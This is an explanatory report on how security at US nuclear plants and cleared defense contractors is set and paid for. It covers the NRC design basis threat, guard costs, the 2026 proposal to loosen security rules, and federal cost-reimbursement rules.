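Critics of the 2007 rule charged that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had based the design basis threat (DBT) on what private guards could handle, and ultimately on what they cost, rather than on the real threat. Since a 1987 court decision, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but it may consider cost for measures beyond adequate protection.

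The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied that it used cost to set the design basis threat (DBT). It said it based the DBT on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards. By citing those limits, the NRC conceded that the DBT depends partly on what private guards can do. In effect, the owner must prepare for the credible threat or for the strongest attackers private guards can reasonably defeat, whichever is weaker. The actual figures are secret, but suppose the credible threat was 30 attackers and private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat 12. The DBT would then include only 12 attackers, even though the plant could still face 30.

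The charge about cost is harder to settle. Weapons law keeps guards from having missiles, but it doesn't limit how many guards a plant can have. The challengers in *Public Citizen* argued that any limit on numbers had to come from cost. The majority replied that keeping a private "standing army" might raise basic problems of feasibility. It might, but spending more on buildings and training would reduce many of those problems.

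The NRC also acknowledged that, when it writes the restricted guidance, it may consider relative costs in choosing between ways to meet a requirement. No public evidence shows that it has reduced the assumed number of attackers to save owners money, but outsiders cannot check.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission weighed costs openly in the truck-bomb rule. It could do so because it regarded the barriers as going beyond adequate protection. An owner could propose other measures against a bomb if full compliance at its site would cost more than the added protection justified.

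### Why the NRC would not mark a boundary

Several commenters wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred owners and public agencies to plan together, so that a plant could draw on all available help in as many situations as possible. It also expected private guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the design basis threat (DBT), even as they became less effective. This is a sensible way to run a response, since guards shouldn't stop defending a plant just because the attackers exceed the DBT.

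However, a joint defense plan does not determine who must pay for the extra defense. The NRC can inspect an owner's defenses against the DBT and order improvements, but it acknowledged that it cannot demand military deployments at nuclear plants. It expected state and federal authorities to use "whatever resources are necessary" against a beyond-DBT attack, but that expectation does not fund a response force or set a deadline for its arrival. Two commenters warned that in some large cities outside help could not reach a plant in time. The NRC treated this as outside the scope of the rule and pointed to joint reviews of response capabilities under the Department of Homeland Security.

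Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners, wrote in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) that the agency had not adequately defined "enemy of the state". He thought the owner's duty should end where the government would have to promote private paramilitary forces, and that cost should not affect that limit. He wanted a separate rule to set the limit, followed by workable federal plans for every threat above it.

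Jaczko also proposed teams of federal, state and local police who would train at nuclear plants and could defend or retake them. He modeled the teams on the urban search and rescue teams that respond to collapsed buildings. His four colleagues approved the rule without these additions. A defined line between private and government defense would have made it easier to ask Congress to fund the teams, though it would not have been enough to create them.

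### Whether the owner must stop a state hacker

The NRC's orders of 2002 and 2003 already required plants to address some computer weaknesses, and the 2007 rule made cyberattack an explicit part of the DBT. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires licensees to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks "up to and including" the DBT. It covers systems including those for safety, security and emergency communications, according to an NRC fact sheet. Each licensee submits a plan to the NRC. Under a 2015 NRC rule, licensees must also notify the agency of certain cyber incidents. For plants under Part 53, NRC guidance refers to "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance".

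None of these provisions specifically addresses hackers who work for foreign governments, so their treatment has to be inferred from the rules as a whole. The attacker's sponsor does not matter under the 2007 test, so the owner must defend against a state hacker whose attack is no stronger than the DBT. The owner has no duty to defend against a stronger attack, even if a criminal gang carries it out. The enemy-of-the-state rule would rarely reduce what the owner must do, because measures such as separating the reactor's controls from the internet protect against criminals as well as governments.

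The public cannot tell how much of the defense against state hacking that leaves to the owner, because the relevant parts of the 2002 and 2003 orders are secret, as cyber guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes. The owner would probably have to stop a foreign intelligence service that used a common password attack. Only people with access to the restricted documents could say whether the owner would also have to stop the same service if it used an unknown software flaw.

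The reasonable-expectation test is also harder to apply to computers than to guards. A company can't legally own anti-aircraft missiles, but it can buy better network security. The government has some advantages, such as being able to spy on foreign hackers and disrupt their computers. In defense, though, a company's main limits are skill, information about the attackers and money. Of these, money is the only one the NRC is not allowed to consider when it decides what protection is adequate.

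The 2007 notice describes a cyberattack as using weaknesses in a site's computers to change or destroy data and code, block access to systems, or stop equipment from working. A state hacker who disabled a reactor's cooling pumps would clearly fit this description, but one who only copied files might not, because the notice does not list copying.

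## Who pays for security at nuclear sites

A reactor owner initially pays for every defense that the design basis threat (DBT) requires. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's page *Security*, American nuclear plants have nearly 9,000 armed officers, or about 160 for each of roughly 55 sites.

The best recent cost figures come from interviews with plant owners and security managers in *Security by Design Business Case Development* (Nelson, Reed et al., 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A site with one reactor spends $22 million to $27 million a year on security, and a site with two spends $25 million to $35 million. Labor can account for up to half of that. A single guard post costs about $500,000, which is probably a yearly figure, since staffing a post around the clock takes four or five people. Several plants also spend $5 million to $10 million every five years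 to replace equipment, and one bullet-resistant enclosure can cost $2.6 million. At these rates, the whole industry spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, though figures from interviews are less precise than audited accounts.

Security costs depend much more on the size of the site than on how much power it produces. According to NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), the average American plant spent $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023 on fuel, operations and capital. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so $25 million of annual security spending adds up to $3.20 per megawatt-hour, a tenth of that total. Two such reactors sharing a $30 million guard force would pay $1.90 per megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt reactor with a $25 million force would pay about $32, roughly the average plant's total cost. This is why companies developing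 small reactors want looser security rules. Nelson and colleagues warn that the cost of a single guard could eliminate the profit of the very smallest reactors.

A plant with thicker walls and fewer entrances would need fewer guards, but the company that designs a reactor usually does not pay to guard it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that designers therefore have little reason to spend money on security, and that the owner later pays more than the design work would have cost.

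### From guards' wages to electric bills

State commissions set a regulated utility's prices to cover its reasonable operating costs, including guards' wages, plus a return on its investments. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders five more guard posts that each cost $500,000 a year, the utility asks the state commission to let it collect another $2.5 million a year from customers. Its shareholders lose only what it spends on the posts before the new prices take effect.

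A bullet-resistant enclosure is a capital investment, so customers repay its cost over its working life and pay shareholders a return on the unpaid balance. The owner therefore has some reason to prefer building enclosures to hiring guards, even where guards would protect the site better.

A rate-setting commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for wasteful spending, but it has little reason to refuse costs that a federal regulator has ordered. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power rates, announced that it would let companies recover prudent spending on security.

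A plant that sells at market prices cannot ask a commission to raise its rates to cover security. Gas-fired plants set the market price in many hours, and they do not need a comparable guard force, so the price in those hours does not include the cost of nuclear guards. The same $2.5 million order would cost a 1,000-megawatt reactor about 32 cents per megawatt-hour, which would come out of the owner's profit. An owner that has sold its power years ahead at a fixed price also cannot pass on the cost. A federal tax credit for existing reactors pays more when a plant's revenue falls, but not when its guards cost more.

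The cost of the same NRC order can thus fall on customers in Georgia, where the state regulates the main utility's prices, and on shareholders in Pennsylvania, where reactors sell power into a competitive market. Reactor owners in Pennsylvania therefore have a stronger reason to fight the order than those in Georgia.

### Paying for the inspectors

Owners also pay for most of their own regulation. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities. The NRC bills licensees for plant inspections at an hourly rate, which has been a little over $300 in recent years. Licensees also pay an annual fee of roughly $5 million per operating reactor toward the NRC's shared costs, only some of which are for security. The NRC resets these charges every year. The 2026 schedule took effect on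 August 17, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

Congress excluded the NRC's "generic homeland security" work from the costs the agency must recover through fees, so taxpayers fund it. Each site owner pays for the inspectors who check its guards.

Hourly billing gives owners a reason to want fewer inspections, and they will soon have fewer. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a new security inspection program that uses about half the resources of the old one, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The agency argues that its inspectors can learn more by watching a plant's most important security operations than by working through a list of separate requirements, and it may be right. But owners will also contribute more to writing the scenarios for mock attacks.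 They have an interest in making those scenarios easy, though the NRC must still approve them.

### What the government supplies without charge

Governments provide some of a plant's protection as in-kind help, meaning services instead of money, and do not bill the owner for it. Federal agencies collect intelligence on possible attackers, and the NRC passes warnings to the plants. The Air Force patrols the skies, and the Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots not to circle over nuclear plants. Local police and the FBI would respond to an attack.

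Government help can still cost nuclear licensees money. When the NRC notifies them of a higher threat level, they must put the matching protective measures in place and pay for the extra shifts. They also pay a fee for the FBI to check workers' fingerprints against criminal records.

Owners can count on some of this help more than the rest. The NRC has a regular system for sending warnings. Police response depends on local agreements, which licensees must keep up to date only "to the extent practicable". The agreements include estimated response times but do not commit the police to meeting them, and a sheriff may send deputies to another emergency instead. Air patrols happen only when the Pentagon decides to fly them.

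The owner's duty is much firmer. Current rules require the owner to provide at least ten armed responders at a reactor, whether or not the police could arrive in time. Keeping ten on duty around the clock costs about $5 million a year, at $500,000 a post.

### The proposal for federal guards

In November 2001 Senator Harry Reid and several colleagues, including Hillary Clinton, introduced a bill to replace nuclear plants' private guards with a federal force run by the NRC. Representative Edward Markey introduced a similar bill in the House. Congress had just voted to put federal employees in charge of airport screening, and supporters thought reactors should get at least as much protection as airport gates.

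The NRC opposed making the guards federal employees, mainly because it would split command. Operators and guards have to work together during an attack. An operator may need to cross a yard to close a valve while guards are shooting across it at an attacker. If the operator answers to the company and the guards answer to the federal government, their orders may conflict, and each side may wait for the other. When commenters raised the idea again during the DBT rulemaking, the NRC also replied that it had no legal authority to make the change.

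The point about authority was correct but did not count against the bills, because their supporters were asking Congress to create that authority. The point about command was stronger, but plants already had to coordinate with outside forces, including the National Guard troops that some governors sent after September 11. Public police guard Britain's reactors, so a divided command can evidently work, though that does not prove it is better.

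Critics of the private guards also thought that owners were spending too little. In 2002 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, interviewed more than 20 guards and reported that guards at only one in four plants were confident they could defeat a terrorist attack. The sample was small, and guards who talk to a watchdog group are probably unhappier than most. Still, the complaints about low pay and limited training were real, and the NRC's 2003 orders on guard forces and training addressed some of the same problems.

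A federal guard force would have had problems too. The plants had around 5,000 guards at the time, more than the NRC's entire staff, and the agency would have had to inspect its own employees. Owners might still have paid for the guards, since Congress could have charged them the cost through NRC fees. As with airport screening, better funding and harder tests might have achieved as much as a change of employer. None of the bills to create a federal force became law, and owners remained responsible for providing and paying for the guards.

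### Weapons sites, naval fuel plants and British reactors

Other nuclear sites divide the work differently, which gives some evidence on whether the standard of defense rises when someone else pays.

The Department of Energy owns the sites that build and maintain American nuclear weapons. It pays contractors to guard them and sets its own standard for the threats they must defend against. The guards have armored vehicles and machine guns. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided about $1 billion for physical security at the eight main sites. That averages more than $100 million per site, several times what a commercial plant spends. But a weapons site is larger than a power station, and a stolen bomb could do more harm than a wrecked reactor, so some of the difference would exist no matter who paid.

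A fairer comparison is with two private fuel plants owned by BWX Technologies, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. They handle highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, mostly to fuel reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. The company hires the guards but can include their cost in the price it charges the government, so taxpayers pay most of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the threat standard and reports on security inspections at these plants together with those at power stations.

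GAO found in 2007 that the Energy Department required its own sites to defend weapons-grade material against a stronger attack than the NRC required of the fuel plants. Taxpayers ultimately paid for most of the guards in both cases, and the material was equally useful to a bomb maker. The standards differed because separate agencies had set them, and the NRC had tied its standard to what a private force could reasonably handle.

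| Site | Sets the threat standard | Provides the guards | Pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial reactor | NRC | Owner or its contractor | Customers or shareholders |
| Weapons site | Energy Department | Contractor | Federal taxpayers |
| Naval fuel plant | NRC | Plant owner | Mostly federal taxpayers |
| British civil nuclear site | British government | Public police force | Operators, and taxpayers where the state owns the operator |

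Cost still affects a security standard when the government pays. GAO reported in 2004 that the Energy Department had taken almost two years after September 11 to issue a new threat standard. Officials had argued about how strong future attackers might be and whether there would be enough money to stop them. For most sites, the standard they chose assumed a weaker threat than the intelligence agencies had described. A department that pays for security from its own budget has a reason to assume a smaller attack, much as a reactor owner does.

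A stricter standard also does not guarantee a better defense. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the Energy Department's uranium plant in Tennessee, and painted slogans on the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. An important camera had been broken for months, and guards were so used to false alarms that they responded slowly. The government had paid for a far more expensive security system than any reactor has, but the contractor had not kept it working.

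In Britain, the charges that nuclear operators paid, as reported to Parliament by Shanks, covered about 90 percent of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary's operating spending in 2024/25. The operators cannot save money by hiring cheaper guards.

The arrangement is weaker at controlling costs, because an operator that objects to the price cannot hire a different force. The British case also does not show that using a public force leads to a higher standard, because the British government, like the NRC, keeps the details of its threat standard secret.

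These cases suggest that the level of defense depends more on who sets the standard than on who pays. The Navy's money did not by itself bring the fuel plants up to the Energy Department's standard, so subsidizing private security may not be enough on its own. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of sites whose most important numbers are secret.

### The NRC's 2026 proposal to loosen security rules

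In June 2026 the NRC proposed to cut what owners must spend. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations, including those on reactor security, to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The NRC (2026) estimated that its proposal would save the industry $557 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion if they are discounted at 3 percent.

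The savings would average less than $1 million per existing site per year, about the cost of two guard posts. That is around 3 percent of the industry's current security spending, and some of the savings would come from changes to drug testing and other rules for workers.

The proposal would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" as the level of protection owners must provide. The NRC argues that this changes nothing in practice, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing and that security rules should not aim for "zero risk". If so, the new wording should not save owners money, but it would make it harder for inspectors to insist on a margin of safety.

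A larger change is in what the guards must prevent. They must currently prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, but the new objective would be to prevent a release of radiation above certain doses, which NRC rules generally set at 25 rem for a person at the edge of the site. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the highest dose anyone outside the site could have received was below 0.1 rem. An owner could therefore meet the new objective even if attackers destroyed the core, as long as the containment held in enough of the radiation. Existing plants could also keep their present defenses, which the NRC says would satisfy the new rule.

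Owners would also run fewer drills. Reactor guards now hold four tactical drills a year, and the proposal would require two. Each guard would join a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, though the plant would still hold at least one a year. The naval fuel plants would go from four exercises a year to no more than three. Whether the Navy or BWX Technologies kept the savings from that reduction would depend on their contracts.

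#### Relying on local police

The proposal would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner work out how many it needs to defeat the DBT. An owner could also rely partly on local police or other outside responders, but would need the commissioners' approval in advance to rely on them entirely.

The conditions are demanding. The owner would have to:

- describe the police role in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the plan would work;
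- build barriers that delay attackers until the police arrive;
- provide several layers of response, so that one failure does not leave the plant undefended;
- have a substitute ready in case the police are weakened or absent.

Police would not have to meet the training standards for plant guards. The owner would only have to offer them periodic training and information about the site. But the police would have to take part in the plant's performance tests, and the owner would remain responsible for defeating any attack within the DBT.

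These provisions do not require the owner to pay the police. An owner that replaced its ten responders with the county's officers could save about $5 million a year, while county taxpayers paid for the officers, their training time and any extra staff. The county could demand payment or refuse to take part, since the NRC does not regulate the sheriff. But a small county that depends on the plant for jobs and taxes would have little bargaining power.

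If every site did this, owners would save more than $250 million a year, about five times what the NRC estimated for the whole proposal. Either the agency expects few owners to give up their responders, or its estimate leaves out the largest possible saving.

Few owners may choose to rely on outside responders. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested them at a hypothetical small reactor. They could provide the required security but did not save money. The plant needed expensive barriers to delay the attackers, and more responders than an on-site force would have, because attackers already inside could take up good positions and fire on the arriving officers. The option might appeal more to an owner if a county paid for the responders, but the total cost to the public would be no lower.

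#### The case for and against

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quotes Lyman, the critic of reactor security, as saying the proposal's "clear objective" is to save owners money on guards. He thinks local police have too many other duties, and too little training and equipment, to replace a dedicated force. He also objects to a standard that would allow a worse radioactive release than Three Mile Island's, and notes that the NRC recently abolished the security office it set up after September 11.

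When it announced the proposal, the NRC (2026) argued that its rules reflected old threats and technologies and that owners should be free to use better technology. Chairman Ho Nieh promised to remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The argument is reasonable for some of the changes. For example, the current rules specify how brightly a plant must light its grounds, which makes little sense if its cameras work in the dark.

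Both sides left out important information about the police. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not mention that an owner would need the commissioners' approval to rely on police alone, and the NRC left the police out of its announcement's list of main changes.

The Union of Concerned Scientists did welcome the proposal's stricter protection against theft of certain reactor fuels. Many planned small reactors would use uranium enriched more than ordinary reactor fuel but less than the Navy's. The basic rules for guarding moderate amounts of this material date from 1979. The proposal would require faster detection of intruders and thefts.

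Another proposed change affects protection against foreign spying more than protection against armed attack. Plants must currently keep the restricted details of their defenses on computers with no network connection. The proposal would let them store these details on protected systems and let staff view them from networked computers. The NRC's reasons include the burden on reactor designers and improvements in cybersecurity. It also argues that the current restriction does not fit a DBT that focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors". But the change would make it easier for a state to steal a plant's security plans, which it could use later or pass to someone else.

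The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the executive order called for final rules within 18 months, which meant by late November. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed January 12, 2027, as the expected date for this rule. Until it is issued, owners must keep at least ten armed responders at each reactor site.

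## How cleared defense contractors are reimbursed for protecting classified work

The company that runs the two naval fuel plants hires its own guards and recovers most of their cost from the government. Much of the defense industry works the same way. A cleared contractor is a company the US government has approved to hold or use classified information. The government sets the contractor's security rules and is also its customer, so the contractor can charge it for much of the cost of following them. The share it recovers depends on its mix of contracts, so two companies that follow the same rules can pay very different amounts.

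### How a company enters the program

In 1990 about 21 federal agencies each had their own security rules for contractors. Two agencies might require different safes for the same kind of document, and the duplication raised the prices the government paid. In January 1993 an executive order replaced the separate systems with a single National Industrial Security Program. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) lists cost savings among the program's original aims.

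The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. It covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

To get a facility clearance, the official decision that a company may have access to classified information up to a certain level, a company needs a sponsor. A federal agency or an already cleared company can sponsor a contractor whose work will require that access. Owning something a foreign government would like to steal generally isn't enough. If bidders don't need to see classified information, the government clears only the winner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines the company, including whether foreign owners could influence it, before granting the clearance.

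The company signs a security agreement to follow the program's operating manual and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Each classified contract comes with a form that identifies what is classified and what protection it needs. An agency can add stricter requirements for a particular contract.

The operating manual is a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. It covers matters such as storage, training, computer systems and how employees' foreign travel is reported. Contractors must also have programs to detect insiders who might misuse their access. In general, a company should protect classified information about as well as the executive branch does, where practicable.

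Unlike a reactor owner's duty, this one has no enemy-of-the-state rule, since the program exists largely because of foreign intelligence services. It also has no design basis threat. The manual mostly prescribes security measures rather than specifying how strong an attacker the contractor must defeat, so a company can comply fully and still lose secrets to a capable spy. The program protects only classified information. Separate rules cover unclassified defense data, and protecting purely commercial secrets is left to the contractor.

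DCSA's inspectors normally review a facility every 12 or 18 months. If they find serious weaknesses, the agency can bar the company from new classified work until it fixes them, and can eventually revoke its clearance. Losing classified work would hurt a company that depends on defense contracts more than most fines would.

The government also pays for background investigations of contractors' employees. A top-secret investigation costs several thousand dollars, so this is worth millions to a company with 1,000 employees who need one. The company pays for the staff time spent on applications and the wages of new employees waiting for clearances to start classified work, but it can try to recover those expenses under the ordinary cost rules.

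Unlike the NRC, DCSA does not bill the companies it inspects.

### Which security costs the government accepts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, determines which costs a contractor can charge to the government. A cost must be reasonable, meaning that a sensible person running a competitive business would have paid it. If the government challenges a cost, the contractor has to show that it was reasonable.

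The cost must also be allocable to the contract. A cost is allocable if the contractor incurred it for that contract alone, if it benefits several contracts and can be divided fairly among them, or if the business could not operate without it, as with the cost of running a head office.

A cost is allowable if it passes both tests and no contract term or specific rule excludes it. Lobbying and loan interest, for example, are not allowable even if the spending was sensible.

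Section 31.205-29 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Plant protection costs*, allows the costs of wages, uniforms and equipment for people who protect the plant, depreciation on security equipment and buildings, and "necessary expenses to comply with military requirements". A defense contractor must provide the protection that the military requires, but it can charge the government for it.

The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025. *Part 31* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's markup of the cost rules, shows only grammatical changes to the section on plant protection, which kept its number and its three items. *FAR 2.0 Update* (2025), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, calls the cost rules as a whole "business as usual".

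The plant protection section does not mention computer security, but the items it lists are only examples. A contractor can charge for a protected network under the general tests, as it would for any other necessary business expense.

#### Direct charges and overhead

A contractor bills a cost directly to a contract if the cost serves only that contract. If it posts a guard outside a room used only for one Navy program, it charges that guard's wages to the Navy contract. The guards at the main gate protect everything inside, so their wages go into an overhead pool, whose costs the contractor spreads over all its contracts by formula. The contractor has to treat similar costs the same way, so it can't charge one gate guard directly to the Navy and also bill the Navy for a share of the others.

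Contractors recover the cost of large purchases slowly. If a contractor builds a $10 million secure facility that it expects to use for 20 years, it can add $500,000 of depreciation to its costs each year, but it has to pay the $10 million up front. The rules don't allow it to charge interest on the loan, although a separate charge called "cost of money" can cover some of the expense of tying up capital. If the classified work ends after five years, the contractor has charged only $2.5 million and has to charge the remaining $7.5 million to other work or take a loss on the building.

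Under the cost rules, a contractor can charge the government for reasonable insurance premiums, but generally not for uninsured losses unless the contract provides for it. If saboteurs destroyed $5 million of a contractor's uninsured test equipment, the contractor would usually bear the loss, even if the government had been paying for most of the guards.

### One security pool spread over three kinds of work

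Suppose a contractor spends $12 million a year on shared security, such as gate guards, alarms and protected networks, and its contracts cost $400 million a year before this overhead. It divides the $12 million among the contracts in proportion to their costs, which adds 3 percent, or $3 for each $100 of work.

Half of the work, $200 million, is on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's actual allowable costs, usually plus a fee. The government pays the $6 million in security costs allocated to that work.

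Another $120 million is on fixed-price government contracts, whose share of the security cost is $3.6 million. The contractor recovers that only if the price it agreed in advance included enough for security. The remaining $80 million is for commercial customers, and its share is $2.4 million. The government pays none of this, so the contractor must recover it from those customers or accept a lower profit.

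Taxpayers therefore pay at least $6 million of the $12 million. If the fixed prices cover their full share, taxpayers pay $9.6 million.

Now suppose that the security pool rises to $16 million a year while all these contracts are running. The rate becomes 4 percent.

| Type of work | Yearly cost before security | Security at 3% | Security at 4% | Who bears the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement, government | $200 million | $6 million | $8 million | Government: $2 million |
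| Fixed-price, government | $120 million | $3.6 million | $4.8 million | Contractor: $1.2 million, unless the government changed the requirements |
| Commercial | $80 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million | Contractor or its commercial customers: $0.8 million |
| Total | $400 million | $12 million | $16 million | $4 million |

The government may not pay its $2 million immediately. Contractors usually bill at a provisional overhead rate during the year, and the two sides settle the difference once they know the actual costs. Cost-reimbursement contracts also have spending limits, and the government doesn't have to pay above the limit unless it agrees to raise it.

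The contractor can't charge the $1.2 million annual shortfall on its fixed-price work to its cost-reimbursement contracts, because the rules don't allow one contract to cover losses on another. It can bid a higher price for its next fixed-price contract, but a competitor with lower security costs may prevent this. If the current fixed-price contracts run for three more years, it will lose $3.6 million before they end.

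#### Changing the pool

The result also depends on how the contractor divides its costs. In this example, commercial work is charged $2.4 million for security, though some of it may have little to do with protecting classified information. If the company moved its commercial business to a separate building with its own locks, and charged the original $12 million pool only to the $320 million of government work, the rate would rise to 3.75 percent. Cost-reimbursement contracts would then be charged $7.5 million instead of $6 million, and fixed-price contracts $4.5 million instead of $3.6 million.

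The government would pay $1.5 million more on its cost-reimbursement contracts for the same guards. That may be fair if the guards protect only government work, but if they also protect the commercial building, the government would be subsidizing the contractor's other customers.

### When the government changes the requirements

A contractor with a fixed-price contract can recover extra security costs if the government caused them. Clause 52.240-92 (formerly 52.204-2) gives it this right. Under the FAR Council's *Part 40* (2026), the contract gets an "equitable adjustment" if the government changes its security classification or requirements and this raises or lowers security costs. The two sides then negotiate a new price, much as they would if the government had changed the product's design.

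The earlier wording, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Security Requirements* (2021), gave contractors the same right. The Department of Defense (2026) has told its contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 40 instead of the codified text.

The new wording is not yet permanent. Agencies are using it through official deviations from the codified regulation while the government formally amends that regulation. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* lists Part 40 among the first proposed rules, published in June 2026. A second set followed in September but omitted the cost rules of Part 31, and the law firm Wiley expected a final set before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026).

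In the example, suppose the pool rose by $4 million because the government raised the work's classification from Secret to Top Secret. The contractor could seek the $1.2 million it would otherwise have lost on its fixed-price contracts. If it succeeded, the government would bear $3.2 million of the increase, and the contractor or its commercial customers would bear $0.8 million.

The contractor might not recover the full $1.2 million, because the clause applies only to contracts that involve classified information. If $50 million of the $120 million were for unclassified products such as boots or trucks, the contractor could not claim the $500,000 attributable to those products under this clause. It would also have to show that the government's change had raised its costs.

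The clause does not help if the contractor's security costs rise while the requirements in its contract stay the same. Guards' wages might rise, or the company might discover that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit its engineers and decide to double its security staff. In either case, its fixed prices would not change. The company could ask the agency to make the new measures a requirement, but the agency could refuse.

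The payment rule therefore works well when the government recognizes a threat and orders a response, and less well when the contractor sees the threat first. The contractor can charge reasonable extra protection to its cost-reimbursement contracts without waiting for an order, but adding protection without an order on fixed-price work reduces its profit.

Revisions to the operating manual are less certain. The clause requires contractors to follow revisions once notified, and a contractor could reasonably argue that a costly revision is a change by the government. An agency might answer that the contractor had already agreed to follow revisions.

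A university on a cost-type research contract has another option if it finds a new classification unworkable. It can notify the agency, and if the two haven't found a solution after 15 days, it can ask to end the contract. The agency must then end all or part of it. The standard clause for companies doesn't include this option.

### What the country spends on classified security

The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that sets policy for the program, has estimated the cost of protecting classified information since fiscal 1995. Its *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* gives the estimates for the first 11 years, and its later annual reports continued the series.

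| Fiscal year | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1997 | $0.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2001 | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2005 | $1.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 2012 | about $1.2 billion | about $10 billion |
| 2017 | about $1.5 billion | about $18 billion |

The government's figure rose almost every year before 2005, while industry's fluctuated. Industry's figure fell by almost three-quarters between 1996 and 1997, then rose by $696 million, or about 85 percent, in 2005. The Defense Department couldn't explain the 2005 increase. Much of the movement in industry's figure probably came from the way the government made the estimate, since contractors are unlikely to have nearly doubled their security spending in a year.

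The office appears not to have published a comparable total since the one for fiscal 2017, so there is no good current figure for what contractors spend, even though the program has been running for more than 30 years.

#### How the industry estimate works

The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement* for the survey describes a method that is simple for contractors but not very precise. DCSA's predecessor sent two questions to security officers at a sample of the 3,888 facilities then approved to store classified material. The sample included all 513 of the larger and more complicated facilities and about a third of the 3,375 simplest.

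Each officer reported what the facility spent on security labor and estimated labor's share of its total security costs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the total. If a facility spends $600,000 on labor and the officer estimates that labor is 60 percent of security costs, the total is $1 million. With the same labor spending, an estimate of 50 percent would give $1.2 million.

The agency then filled in missing answers based on those from similar facilities, removed outliers, and multiplied each group's average by the number of facilities in the group. It calculated a likely range for the total, and the oversight office used the top of that range. Only about two-thirds to 72 percent of the facilities surveyed had returned usable answers.

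Using the top of the range makes the estimate too high, if anything. But the survey left out cleared companies that don't store classified material at their own sites. Their employees work with it at government offices or at other contractors' sites. These companies account for most cleared facilities, though each probably spends much less than a facility that stores classified material.

The $1.5 billion figure, taken at face value, averages a little under $400,000 for each of the 3,888 facilities. American reactor owners spend about the same total on about 55 sites. Unlike reactors, most cleared facilities don't need a large armed guard force to stop a truck bomb, and many have little more than a safe, an alarm and a part-time security officer.

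#### Why the two columns do not add up

The oversight office added the government and industry estimates to get a national total of $9.2 billion for 2005. That total may count some money twice, because industry's estimate is what contractors spend on security before any reimbursement. If an agency included its payments for contractors' security in its own estimate, the same dollars would appear in both.

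In the example above, the contractor would report $12 million of security spending. If the Navy had reimbursed $6 million of that and reported it as its own security spending, the national total would include $18 million for security that cost $12 million. The office described no step for removing such overlaps, and its data do not show how large they are.

Contractors recovered some of the $1.5 billion in industry's column for 2017 through cost-reimbursement contracts and some through fixed prices, so the column also does not measure what they paid in the end. The oversight office warned that many of the expenses would continue even if there were no classified information, because organizations need guards and locks for other reasons.

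### What the money buys

Foreign governments and companies try to get past these defenses. GAO reports that in 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology from contractors. Electronics, software, and command and communications systems were the most common targets. Nearly two-thirds of the incident reports involved East Asia and the Pacific or the Near East.

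These are reports of suspicious contacts, so they show spies' interest more than their success. An engineer might report an odd conference invitation, but a skilled spy might never arouse suspicion. The number of reports also rises when employees become more alert.

Government inspections are another way to judge how well the defenses work. In fiscal 2025 DCSA recorded 815 security violations, meaning failures to follow the manual that could reasonably have exposed classified information. Contractors reported most of them themselves. The most common was a "data spill", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system. By September 2025 DCSA had closed 576 of the cases.

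DCSA also listed 1,032 known weaknesses that contractors had not fixed. The largest groups involved security procedures and training, and information systems accounted for about 11 percent. Almost four-fifths had been open for 90 days or less, so contractors seem to fix most problems fairly quickly once an inspector finds them.

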